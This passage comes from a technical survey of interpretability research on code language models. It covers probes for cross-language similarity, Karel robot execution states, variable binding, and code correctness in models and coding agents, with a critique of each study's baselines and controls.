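| Target language only | 89.5 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| Several languages, without the query's | 49.0 | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| Several languages, including the query's | 29.9 | 34.6 | 41.7 |

The fall from 89.5 to 29.9 shows how strongly language affected the ranking. CodeT5+ could find the right C program among C programs, but unrelated programs in the query's own language often ranked first when the search included them. Removing the language directions recovered only part of the loss. Subtracting averages made results worse in three of the five models, perhaps because it also removed some information about the task.

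The correction didn't help UniXcoder, which had learned to align languages during pre-training, or the models that Utpala and colleagues had fine-tuned on translated pairs. It is therefore mainly useful for models without such training.

Utpala and colleagues call the two parts "syntax" and "semantics", but what remains after removing the language may not be meaning. Translations often keep the original's variable names, numbers and order of steps, which would also remain. Renaming the variables in the translations would show how much the search depended on their names.

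### Middle layers and pivot languages

Large generative models seem to reduce the effect of programming language on their own in their middle layers. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, compared functions with renamed copies and with versions in other languages. Similarity was highest around layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Syntax was hardest to decode in the same regions, which they call "concept layers".

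Yin and colleagues call their method representational similarity analysis, but they average the cosine similarities of matching pairs instead of comparing two sets of distances. This average is hard to interpret without the same average for unrelated programs, because a layer that makes all vectors more alike will also make matching pairs look more similar.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, from September 2026, measured this effect in StarEncoder, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using 7,735 contest solutions in 11 languages. Randomly paired programs had an average cosine similarity between 0.74 and 0.98, depending on the model and layer. Length was another problem, since solutions averaged 279 characters in Python and 1,705 in Rust. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the correlation between a language's average length and its similarity to English descriptions reached 0.96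 in absolute value. The study therefore subtracted the overall average vector and used only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

Its main question was whether the models organise other programming languages around one "pivot" language. Although *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) had found Java and C# closely aligned with the rest, no language was consistently central after the two corrections. Python and Ruby were close to each other in all three models, but C and C++ formed a strong pair in only two.

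A second test measured how useful each language would be as an intermediate step. For a source language $L$ and a candidate pivot $P$, the study took solutions to the same problems in both, stored their vectors as the rows of $A$ and $B$, and found the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best matched them:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I}\,\lVert (A-\mu_L)R - (B-\mu_P)\rVert$$

Here $\mu_L$ and $\mu_P$ are the average vectors of the two languages. The study mapped the queries and candidates into the pivot's space this way, then searched 100 programs in the target language for the one that solved the same problem.

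For searches from code to code, the six best pivots performed almost equally well, with PHP, C++ and JavaScript slightly ahead. For searches from English to code, Ruby and Python were clearly the best. The mean reciprocal rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only about 0.2 for code queries and at most 0.14 for English queries, compared with about 0.05 for a random order. So the models' vectors share some information about the problem across languages, but not enough for a rotation to make searching reliable.

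The study also supports Yin and colleagues' finding about depth, with better controls. It subtracted the similarity between mismatched programs from the similarity between solutions to the same problem, and the difference was largest in the middle to later layers. This fits the results of its probes for problem type, which peaked at 50% to 60% of the depth in CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder and later in StarEncoder. These probes had no word-count baseline, so some of what they detect may be shared vocabulary.

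## Decoding execution states from a model trained on robot programs

An execution trace represents a program's behaviour more closely than a description of its task does, because it records what the program does at every step. Testing whether a model's hidden states contain a trace is hard with real code, because a program's state can hold any number of variables and the training data may include worked traces. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024; first version 2023) avoided both problems by training a model from scratch on a tiny language. The model is small by today's standards, but they knew exactly what its training data contained.

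### The robot and its programs

Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s in which a robot moves around a grid. Jin and Rinard used grids of 8 by 8 squares, with obstacles and piles of up to ten markers, and kept only five commands. The `move` command takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` rotate it by 90 degrees, `putMarker` adds a marker to the robot's square, and `pickMarker` removes one.

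Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. The programs have no branches or loops, so each command produces exactly one new state. They ran every program on five random grids. Each training text lists the five starting grids with their final grids and then gives the program, but leaves out the states in between.

A generative model with 350 million parameters learned to predict the next token of these texts. Given 10,000 new sets of grids, it wrote a program that turned all five starting grids into the right final grids in 92.4% of cases. Some of these programs may still differ from the original on other grids. The programs it wrote were shorter on average than the originals, so the model wasn't just imitating its training programs. For the first half of training, only about 10% of its programs were correct, and it often wrote the same few programs whatever the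 grids. Most of the improvement came in the last quarter.

### Reading the robot's state

The probes predict a simplified version of each state, much as abstract interpretation replaces exact values with approximate ones. For example, an analysis that keeps only the signs of numbers can determine that a negative number times a positive one is negative, but not the sign of their sum.

Jin and Rinard kept three facts about the robot: its position relative to where it started, the direction it faces, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. They left out the markers and the rest of the grid. The current facts and the next command are not enough to update all three. After a turn, for example, whether an obstacle is ahead depends on the grid. Tracking all three therefore requires the starting grid as well as the commands.

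For each command the model wrote, Jin and Rinard averaged its hidden states over all layers into one vector of 1,024 numbers. The probe had to predict what the three facts would be after that command ran. The model computes these hidden states when choosing the command, before receiving it as input, so even the "current" state is one command ahead of the model's input.

They call the score semantic content. It is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

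$$S = \left(a_{\text{position}} \times a_{\text{direction}} \times a_{\text{obstacle}}\right)^{1/3}$$

After one command, the linear probe correctly predicted the position in 85.0% of cases, the direction in 46.7% and the obstacle in 73.7%, which gives a score of 66.4. Over all commands, the linear probe scored 63.2, a probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1, and one with two hidden layers scored 82.3.

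The two-layer probe's accuracy on position fell from 93.3% after one command to 62.9% after eight, as it would if something were following the program step by step and accumulating errors. This decline is also evidence against simple recall, because every program in the training texts had at least six commands, so the model had never seen the result of a shorter one. Recall may still have helped a little, since the linear probe predicted direction best after exactly six commands, the shortest length in the training data.

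The obstacle scores stay between 73% and 81% for every probe and number of commands. If the square ahead is usually free, always answering "no obstacle" might score about as well.

The probes' scores and the share of correct programs rose together during the second half of training, with an $R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.90. This is weak evidence of a connection, since it comes from about ten snapshots of one model and almost any two measures that improve with training would correlate.

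### Changing what the commands mean

The hidden states might contain only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far. The probe could then learn to execute the commands itself, since it is trained to predict the states they produce. This is a serious possibility because the two-layer probe has more than half a million weights. Control tasks with random labels can't test for it, because random states wouldn't follow from the commands.

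Jin and Rinard instead changed what the commands mean:

| Command | Flipped meaning | Adversarial meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | turn left |
| `putMarker` | put a marker | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | turn right |

Suppose a robot facing north runs `turnRight` and then `move`, with no obstacles nearby. Under the original meanings, it turns east and moves one square. Under the flipped meanings, it turns west and moves one square. Under the adversarial meanings, `turnRight` moves it one square north and `move` turns it left, so it ends up facing west.

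They kept the model and its hidden states unchanged, recomputed the traces under each set of command meanings, and trained new probes to predict the new states. If the hidden states hold only a list of commands, a probe should learn any set of meanings about equally well. If they hold the robot's real state, a probe for different meanings has to infer the new states from the original ones and should do worse.

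| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the changed meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model itself represents what the programs do. But the two-layer probe lost only 1.7 points on the flipped meanings. With 10,000 test cases, that drop is more than sampling error would explain, though it does little to distinguish the two hypotheses. Without obstacles, the flipped path is a mirror image of the original, so a large probe that could read the real state could also work out the mirrored one. A large probe that ran a list of commands could run it under either set of meanings.

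The linear probe lost 5.9 points, and its result is more informative because it can't do the mirroring as easily. A robot that starts facing north needs east and west swapped, while one that starts facing east needs north and south swapped. A weighted sum of direction and starting direction can't express that rule.

The adversarial drops are larger, but this may be because the adversarial task is harder. Jin and Rinard (2024) raise this objection to their own control in a follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing*. The two marker commands leave all three facts unchanged under the original meanings but turn the robot under the adversarial ones. If all five commands were equally common, the robot would turn on four steps out of five instead of two.

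### Hiding the final grids

The follow-up also identifies a problem with the prompt, which includes the final grids produced by running the program under the original meanings. If the robot ends up three squares east of its start, it was probably already east of there a command or two earlier. This makes a probe more accurate for the original states and less accurate for the others, so the drops could come from the prompt rather than from the model following the commands.

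Jin and Rinard had already run a relevant test, in which they replaced the final grids with empty ones and fed the model the original programs instead of letting it write its own. The table shows how many points each probe lost under the changed meanings when decoding the state after the last command the model had read.

| Probe | Flipped, final grids shown | Flipped, hidden | Adversarial, final grids shown | Adversarial, hidden |
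|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.5 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| One hidden layer | 1.9 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| Two hidden layers | 1.7 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The drop under the flipped meanings almost disappears, as it would if the final grids had caused it. Jin and Rinard caution that the model never saw empty final grids in training, so its hidden states may not be coherent. But the probes still scored between 60.5 and 82.5 under the original meanings. The hidden states therefore contained the information needed to follow the robot, but the probes could decode it almost as well under the flipped meanings as under the original ones.

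The adversarial drop remains, but for the linear probe nearly all of it is in the robot's direction, where the drop reached 25 points, compared with less than 6 for position. The extra turns would make direction in particular harder to predict.

*Latent Causal Probing* fixes both problems. It uses random programs, replaces the final grid with a copy of the starting grid, and keeps the meanings of the marker commands unchanged. It swaps the meanings of the other three commands, so that `turnRight` turns left, `turnLeft` moves and `move` turns right.

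It also works out when such a comparison is valid. Let $a(X, Y)$ be a probe's accuracy when the language model learned from programs run under meanings $X$ and the probe's labels come from meanings $Y$. Call the real meanings $M$ and the altered ones $M'$. To find out how much the model's training contributed, one would want $a(M, M) - a(M', M)$, which requires training a second language model in a world where the commands mean something else. The cheaper comparison keeps the model and changes only the labels. If $a(M, M') \ge a(M', M)$, then

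$$a(M, M) - a(M, M') \le a(M, M) - a(M', M)$$

so the cheap comparison can't overstate the contribution. The condition should hold when the two sets of meanings are equally hard to learn, as they are when three commands trade places.

With this control, the one-layer and two-layer probes did about 12 and 15 points better on the real meanings for states after six to ten commands, the program lengths for which the model had seen final grids in training. For shorter and longer programs, the advantage was about 4 and 7 points, although the raw accuracies were higher. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero. They attribute this to the similarity of mirrored paths and argue that one positive result from a valid control is enough.

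They are right that it rules out a neutral list of commands, but the model could produce the positive result without tracking the robot. It may have learned to represent `turnLeft` and `turnRight` as similar commands and `move` as different. Meanings that treat the two turns alike would then be easier for a probe to learn. That would produce an advantage when `move` is swapped with a turn but none when the two turns are swapped with each other, which is the pattern they found. Controls that compare whole states with the same commands in a different order might separate the two explanations.

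### States the program has not reached yet

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two commands ahead. They compared the results with those of a predictor that is given the exact current state and predicts that it will stay the same.

| Predictor | Current state | One command later | Two commands later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
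| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Perfect current state, no change | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only the two-layer probe beat this baseline, by 1.7 points, and only when predicting two commands ahead. Jin and Rinard suggest that the model encodes what it will write before writing it, but the evidence looks weak from these numbers alone.

The baseline is unfair to the probes, however, because none of them decodes the current state perfectly. If the two-layer probe repeated its prediction of the current state, and its errors were unrelated to whether the state was about to change, its score two commands ahead would be roughly 0.823 × 0.756, or 62%. It actually scored 77%. By the same calculation, the linear probe would score about 48%, but it scored 60%. So the hidden states contain information about later states.

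This is less surprising than it sounds because the final grids in the model's prompt show where the robot must end up. The model has to choose commands that lead there, so a probe could predict the next few positions from the destination even if the model hadn't planned any particular commands. Silva and colleagues look for a similar kind of anticipation in coding agents, which aren't shown the finished result.

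### From a robot to variables

Ordinary code differs from Karel in two ways that matter for probing. The robot has one small state that each command updates, while a Python function may have dozens of variables, and any given line leaves most of them untouched. Jin and Rinard's model was also always given starting grids, whereas a function in a search index usually comes without an input, so there is no single trace for its embedding to record.

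Even a model that tracks variables almost perfectly may not store them all in one place. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer model from scratch on programs of 16 assignments followed by a question. A shorter example is `a = 7`, `b = a`, `c = 2`, followed by a question about the value of `b`. In the full programs, the model must follow up to four assignments and ignore the rest. The trained model answered correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

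Linear probes were trained to predict, at the end of each line, the value of every variable assigned so far. The probe on the best layer predicted the right value for only 30.9% of assigned variables, compared with 10% for guessing a digit, and the complete state in 8.9% of cases. By the usual interpretation of probing, this low accuracy means that the model hardly tracks its variables.

Interventions, by contrast, showed the value passing from line to line. The researchers ran a copy of each program with a different starting number and moved hidden states from that run into the original one. In the example, the 7 would reach the second line's `a`, and from there the final question about `b`. Swapping only the ten hidden-state components most associated with numbers changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time.

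Each hidden state depends only on earlier tokens, and the question comes last. While processing `b = a`, the model has no information about which variable it will have to report, so it must treat relevant and irrelevant assignments alike. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the model tracks only the variables it needs therefore can't be quite right. The model seems more likely to store each value near the line that assigned it and retrieve the right one when the question arrives. A probe applied to a single vector would then fail to recover all the values, even though none is missing.

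*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models built to have few connections. In one task, the model must track whether a variable named `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name into the hidden state of the assigned value, `set()` or `""`. When the variable appears again, a head two layers later uses the name to find that hidden state and retrieves the type from it. An embedding taken from the last token may therefore omit values that the model could easily retrieve from earlier tokens.

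### When the model can use an answer

Chen and colleagues found a gap in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B between the layer where a probe can decode a program's single-digit answer and the layer where the model can use it. The gap appeared in all 16 models they tested, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Over 24,300 programs, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of a model's depth.

The prompt without code, into which they move each hidden state to test whether the model can use it, favours some digits by itself, especially 1. They therefore subtract the scores that this prompt produces without the moved state:

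$$z_\ell = z_\ell^{\text{moved}} - z^{\text{question only}}$$

The state from layer $\ell$ passes if the correct digit then has the highest score. Removing the code doesn't seem to distort the test much. When Chen and colleagues instead left the code in place and blocked the question's access to it after a given layer, accuracy followed nearly the same curve over the layers (a correlation of 0.98).

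The probe's side of the comparison is more doubtful. On average, it first gave the right answer between 10% and 19% of the way through the model, depending on the type of program. In a 28-layer model that is about layer 3 to 5, which seems early for the model to have executed several lines of code. The probe could make good guesses without any execution, because some programs only pass along a value already written in the code, and some digits are more common answers than others. Requiring the probe to be right for three layers in a row left the average gap at around ten layers. This rules out isolated lucky guesses, but not a guess that stays the same from layer to layer. Testing a classifier that saw only the digits in the program would show how much of the early success such guesses could explain.

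The outcome after the probe succeeds depends on the type of program. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and excludes the few programs for which the probe never found the answer.

| Type of program | Usable and kept | Usable, then lost | Settled on a wrong digit | Never settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Choosing a branch | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
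| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| The same loop written out line by line | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |
| Nested function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |

When the model failed on nested calls, the answer had usually never become usable. With arithmetic, the model more often reached the right answer and then lost it. Going from two arithmetic steps to four raised the share of lost answers from 25.4% to 47.5%. Two layers after the answer first became usable, Chen and colleagues mixed the earlier hidden state back in. The model then gave the right answer in 48% of the cases where it had otherwise lost it, averaged over the six types of program. A probe on the final layer alone would therefore miss some answers that the model had reached.

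The loop pairs directly test whether a program's form affects how a model handles the same behaviour. In each pair, one program repeats an update in a `for` loop and the other writes the update out the same number of times. Both start from the same values and carry out the same steps, so they return the same result. The probe found the answer at about the same depth for both, but the model more often failed to make the answer usable when the updates were written out.

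For programs that update two variables at once, Chen and colleagues traced the difference to the last few layers. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They copied the feed-forward output of layers 25 and 26 from the loop version into the written-out version. This closed 83% of the gap in the correct answer's score but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers, so other differences must remain. Copying output from the loop version of an unrelated program, at layer 26 alone, closed 30% of the gap and corrected no answers.

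### Values that are already in the prompt

A probe for a variable's value can take a shortcut when the value appears in the code. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares its probes with guessing among the values visible in the prompt, a much harder baseline to beat than guessing among all possible values. It focuses on cases where the model itself answers wrongly.

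When six models gave wrong answers about synthetic Python programs, the probes still recovered the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as this baseline. But the right value was often the model's second-ranked answer, and in all six models the probe did no better than the scores the model gives to possible answers. The result therefore does not show that the models contained correct information that was missing from their outputs.

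A small example from the same paper shows why a wrong answer doesn't mean the information has been lost. Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B, and always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always answers A, but the correct answer can be read from B's score. A probe that succeeds where the model fails may therefore have found only information that is already in the model's output scores.

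On real code the probes did much worse. Ravulapalli and Chadha executed reference solutions from two standard sets of Python exercises and probed four code models for a variable's final value. The probes were 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as guessing among the values in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. In a separate task about objects in boxes, probes recovered what the text first said about the boxes in 54% to 87% of cases, but the contents after later changes in at most 29%.

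These negative results are weak because the models made few errors on some tasks and some of the data are not public. One task yielded only 7 to 12 wrong answers per model, when the plan called for at least 40. Still, the study identifies a problem for any probe of variable values in ordinary code, including those behind the early successes that Chen and colleagues report. Without a baseline for visible values, a probe that copies a number from the text looks the same as one that reads the result of a computation.

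Direct replications of the Karel probes are scarce. *Future Token Prediction* (2024) rebuilt the task with a million programs, but used it to compare how well two model designs write programs. Other researchers have put intermediate states into the training data. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) reports that models trained on execution traces predict the order of execution very well, but that variables and return values become harder to predict when the model has to skip several steps. Code World Model, which *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on traces of more than 120 million Python functions. It can predict a program's execution line by line, so it is a natural model to probe for variable values. Decoding those values would not show that models learn to track states from ordinary code, since this model's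 training data included the states explicitly.

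## Decoding whether code passes its tests

A test run reduces a whole execution to one label, pass or fail. Researchers can get this label for real programs by running their tests. The label reflects what the code does, although passing a test suite doesn't prove a program correct. Most studies that probe large language models for test results use code that language models wrote.

### Picking one function out of four

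Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction in hidden states that separates correct from incorrect code. They used two Python benchmarks: HumanEval, which has short self-contained exercises, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external libraries. For each task, they paired the benchmark's reference solution with a language model's attempt that failed the tests. They subtracted one program's last-token hidden state from the other's, and took the direction along which these differences varied most. A program's score is the dot product of its hidden state with that direction.

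In their main test, they used the score to try to pick the reference solution from four candidates. The other three were failed attempts by other models. They compared the score with the probability each model assigned to the code and with the confidence the model expressed when asked. In a second test, each model wrote ten solutions per task, and they used the score to try to pick a correct one. The table gives the percentage of BigCodeBench tasks on which each method picked correct code.

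| Model (7–8 billion parameters) | Four candidates: probability | Four candidates: best stated confidence | Four candidates: direction | Own ten solutions: random pick | Own ten solutions: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 50.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| OpenCoder | 6.4 | 27.3 | 56.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

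With four candidates to choose from, the direction picked the correct one clearly more often than the other methods did. But the correct candidate was always a benchmark's reference solution, and the wrong ones were always model-written. Choosing by probability scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models almost always rated at least one model-written attempt as more likely than the reference. The two kinds of code evidently differ in style, so the direction may partly have separated reference solutions from model-written code, rather than correct code from incorrect code.

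When all the candidates came from the same model, the advantage disappeared. This second test is weak evidence by itself, because few of the solutions were correct and the gaps are only three to eight tasks out of 367. On HumanEval, where correct solutions were common, choosing solutions with the direction did better than choosing at random for Qwen (85.1% against 64.5%) and Mistral, the same for CodeLlama, and worse for OpenCoder (63.6% against 76.9%).

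*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) tested 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, training data, benchmark and model. No combination was best everywhere. On BigCodeBench, one version of the method scored 71% to 77% when it averaged the hidden states over the whole response, compared with 48% to 54% when it used the last token. On HumanEval, the last token worked better.

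They also fitted directions on pairs of a reference solution and a mutated version of it, which removes most differences in style. On BigCodeBench, these directions separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy. When used to choose among the four original candidates, these scored 19.6%, compared with 56.7% for directions fitted on model-written failures. Using the benchmark's own candidates to choose the layer raised the 19.6% to 32.9%.

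Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from its mutation differs from judging independent attempts. Style could also explain the drop. Both programs in a mutation pair share the reference's style, so a direction fitted on such pairs can't learn to use style. On HumanEval the drop was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%, so the directions probably do detect faults to some extent there.

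### Correct code or an easy task?

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) avoided the difference in style by probing each model only on its own code. Five code models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, each wrote ten solutions per task for HumanEval and MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The probe, a small network with two hidden layers, received the last token's hidden state from the final layer.

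On tasks kept out of training, the probes were right 73% to 79% of the time. Classifiers built on CodeBERT and CodeT5+, which received only the finished code, reached 64% to 75%. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 75% to 86% when asked to judge the code.

Probes trained on MBPP did much worse on HumanEval, where their accuracy was 56% to 69%. For two of the five models, always answering "correct" would have done better. For example, 79% of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's HumanEval solutions were correct, but the probe's accuracy was 65%. On a third benchmark, where the models wrote functions for existing projects, accuracy was 75% to 86%, but 75% to 88% of the solutions were wrong, so always answering "incorrect" would have done about as well.

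A probe can score well even on held-out tasks by recognising which tasks are hard, so its score may have little to do with the code. Suppose a model solves an easy task in nine of ten attempts and a hard task in one of ten. A probe that detects only which task an attempt belongs to, and gives every attempt at the easy one the higher score, has an AUC of 0.90 over the twenty attempts.

Comparing attempts at the same task removes this advantage. Let $T$ be the set of tasks with at least one passing and one failing attempt, and let $s$ be the probe's score:

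$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} P\big(s(x_t^{+}) > s(x_t^{-})\big)$$

Here $x_t^{+}$ is a random passing attempt at task $t$, $x_t^{-}$ is a random failing attempt, and a tie counts as half. The probe in the example gives all attempts at a task the same score, so its AUC within tasks is 0.5.

Bui and colleagues don't report this measure, but their results by task difficulty bear on it. Their probes worked better on easy and hard tasks than on medium ones. They attribute this to the model's confidence being clearer at the extremes. But a probe that detected only task difficulty would produce the same pattern, because nearly all attempts at easy tasks pass, nearly all attempts at hard ones fail, and only medium tasks have a mix of passes and failures.

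The other result suggests that the probes also detect something about individual solutions. Bui and colleagues used the probe to choose among several solutions to the same task, so task difficulty couldn't help with the choice. The share of tasks solved rose by four to six percentage points on held-out tasks, and by one to three points on the new benchmark and in existing projects. The gains are small, and four points on the held-out tasks is at most about three tasks, but all nine comparisons showed a gain.

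Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed a model before it had written any code. Qwen3-4B made one attempt at each of 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, and passed 40.1% of them. A linear probe used the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict whether the attempt would pass, with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco subtracted the part of each hidden-state component that prompt length could predict linearly.

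This probe can't detect whether a particular program is correct, because it uses a hidden state that the model computes from the prompt. Every attempt at a task would start from the same vector, so the AUC within tasks would be exactly 0.5. The probe estimates the model's chance of solving the task. That could help decide which tasks to send to a stronger model, but it is not evidence that the vector represents a program's behaviour.

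Prompt length is also a weak baseline for difficulty. LiveCodeBench divides its tasks into easy, medium and hard. If the tiers were equally large and the model solved 80%, 30% and 10% of them, its overall pass rate would be 40%, and predicting success from the tier alone would give an AUC of 0.82. The real pass rates may be closer together, but the probe needs to beat the tier baseline to show that it detects more than rough difficulty.

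### Coding agents working on real projects

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs tests over many steps, so the program changes while the model works. Silva and colleagues recorded 22,714 agent runs on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are changes to real software projects. The agents used two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with up to ten runs per task. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits.

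After every edit, Silva and colleagues saved the program and checked whether it parsed or compiled, whether it passed all the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it failed any test it had originally passed. They recorded the model's hidden state at every fifth token it wrote and labelled that state with the results of the checks on the latest edit. Linear probes at five depths predicted each label. The table shows the AUC at the best layer.

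| Label | Verified, Laguna | Verified, Qwen | Pro, Laguna | Pro, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Passes all tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fewer failing tests | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a passing test | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

With shuffled labels, the AUC was about 0.50 throughout. The probes for full correctness did best at layer 21 or 31 of 40, and so did most of the probes for the other test results. Bui and colleagues also found that the middle layers were usually best. Silva and colleagues report AUCs of 0.63 to 0.78 for the two kinds of correctness probe (all tests passing and fewer failing) on the benchmark the probes had not been trained on.

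Parsing is the simplest property, but it was the hardest to decode on SWE-bench Verified. More than 92% of its labels are positive, because the models rarely write invalid Python. A rare label doesn't by itself lower AUC, but it leaves the probe few broken programs to learn from. Thousands of recorded tokens can come from a single broken program, so there are far fewer independent examples than tokens. Training also does little to make the probe detect broken programs, since always predicting "parses" is already correct more than 92% of the time.

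SWE-bench Pro includes more programming languages, and only 52% to 57% of its parsing labels are positive. Its higher AUC may still be weak evidence that the probes detect broken code. The probes reached AUCs of 0.73 and 0.76 at the first layer, where hidden states contain little information from the surrounding context. If code in some languages failed to compile more often, a probe could reach these scores by recognising the language.

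A more serious problem for the test-result probes is that the agent's context contains the output of tests it has already run. If a test run after an edit prints "2 failed", attention can copy that information into the hidden states of later tokens. A probe could then decode it even if the model had worked out nothing about the program's behaviour. The agent's tests may differ from the benchmark's, so their output is a strong clue to the label but doesn't always match it.

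The shuffled-label check can't rule this out, since it gives about 0.50 wherever the signal comes from. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states also carry information about the task and the earlier conversation, but they don't measure how much that information contributes. It would help to score the probes only on tokens written after an edit and before the next test run, and to train a classifier on the conversation text alone.

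A probe can also score above 0.50 by detecting whether the agent has edited the program yet. Before the first edit, the labels "fewer failing tests" and "breaks a passing test" are always negative, because they compare the program with its original version. "Passes all tests" should also be negative then, because the original program still lacks the required change. The step number would have been a useful baseline, since it tracks progress through the run.

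Task difficulty could also contribute, since no program passes all the tests on a task that the agent never solves. Transfer between benchmarks doesn't exclude any of these explanations, because test output, progress and difficulty can look similar in both. With up to ten runs per task, the data would allow a comparison within tasks, but Silva and colleagues don't report one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for agent runs. It takes hidden states after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns and compares linear probes with a baseline that uses only the number of turns and the token position.

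### Predicting the results of later edits

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the labels up to 50 steps ahead. For full correctness in Laguna, the AUC fell from about 0.77 at the current step to 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro. It then levelled off, at about 0.52 and 0.60 at 50 steps. They conclude that agents represent programs they have not yet written, with a "latent programming horizon" of roughly 25 steps.

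This conclusion is doubtful because each label stays the same until the next edit. With a median of two edits per run, the label 25 steps ahead is often the same as the current one. A probe that detected only the current state would therefore predict future labels better than chance, and its AUC would decline with distance because more edits would occur in between. Jin and Rinard compared their future-state probes with a predictor that assumed no change, but Silva and colleagues have no such baseline.

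Task difficulty would explain the plateau, because a task that is hard now is still hard 50 steps later. To show that the hidden states anticipate particular edits, a probe would need to predict changes, for example by distinguishing failing programs that the next edit will fix from those it won't.

### Changing what the model writes

A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information when it writes code. Tahimic and Cheng (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* by changing hidden states in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, as it solved MBPP problems.

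A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. For a hidden state $x$, it computes

$$a = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching number in $a$ gives its strength. Here $a$ has eight times as many numbers as $x$, but training penalises non-zero values, so only a few are non-zero at once. Each direction is meant to represent one recognisable feature, whereas a single number in $x$ usually mixes several.

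Tahimic and Cheng took hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They searched all 26 layers for directions that behaved differently on problems the model went on to solve and on those it failed. One direction predicted failure with an F1 score of 0.821, which they describe as reliable. But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so a predictor that always answered "wrong" would have a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and nearly the same score:

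$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.701 \times 1}{0.701 + 1} = 0.82$$

The AUC of about 0.6 reflects the weakness of this signal better than the F1 score does. The F1 score rose to 0.986 when the model sampled more randomly, which the paper describes as robust error detection. But a classifier that always answered "wrong" would get the same score if 97% of the programs were wrong, and more random sampling does tend to produce more wrong programs.

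Adding a direction associated with success to the hidden states fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At a pass rate of 29.9%, that is about 28 programs fixed and 44 broken per 1,000 problems. The intervention also increased the share of attention on the test cases in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points, from which they conclude that successful code generation depends more on test cases than on problem descriptions. That doesn't follow, because the same intervention broke more programs than it fixed.

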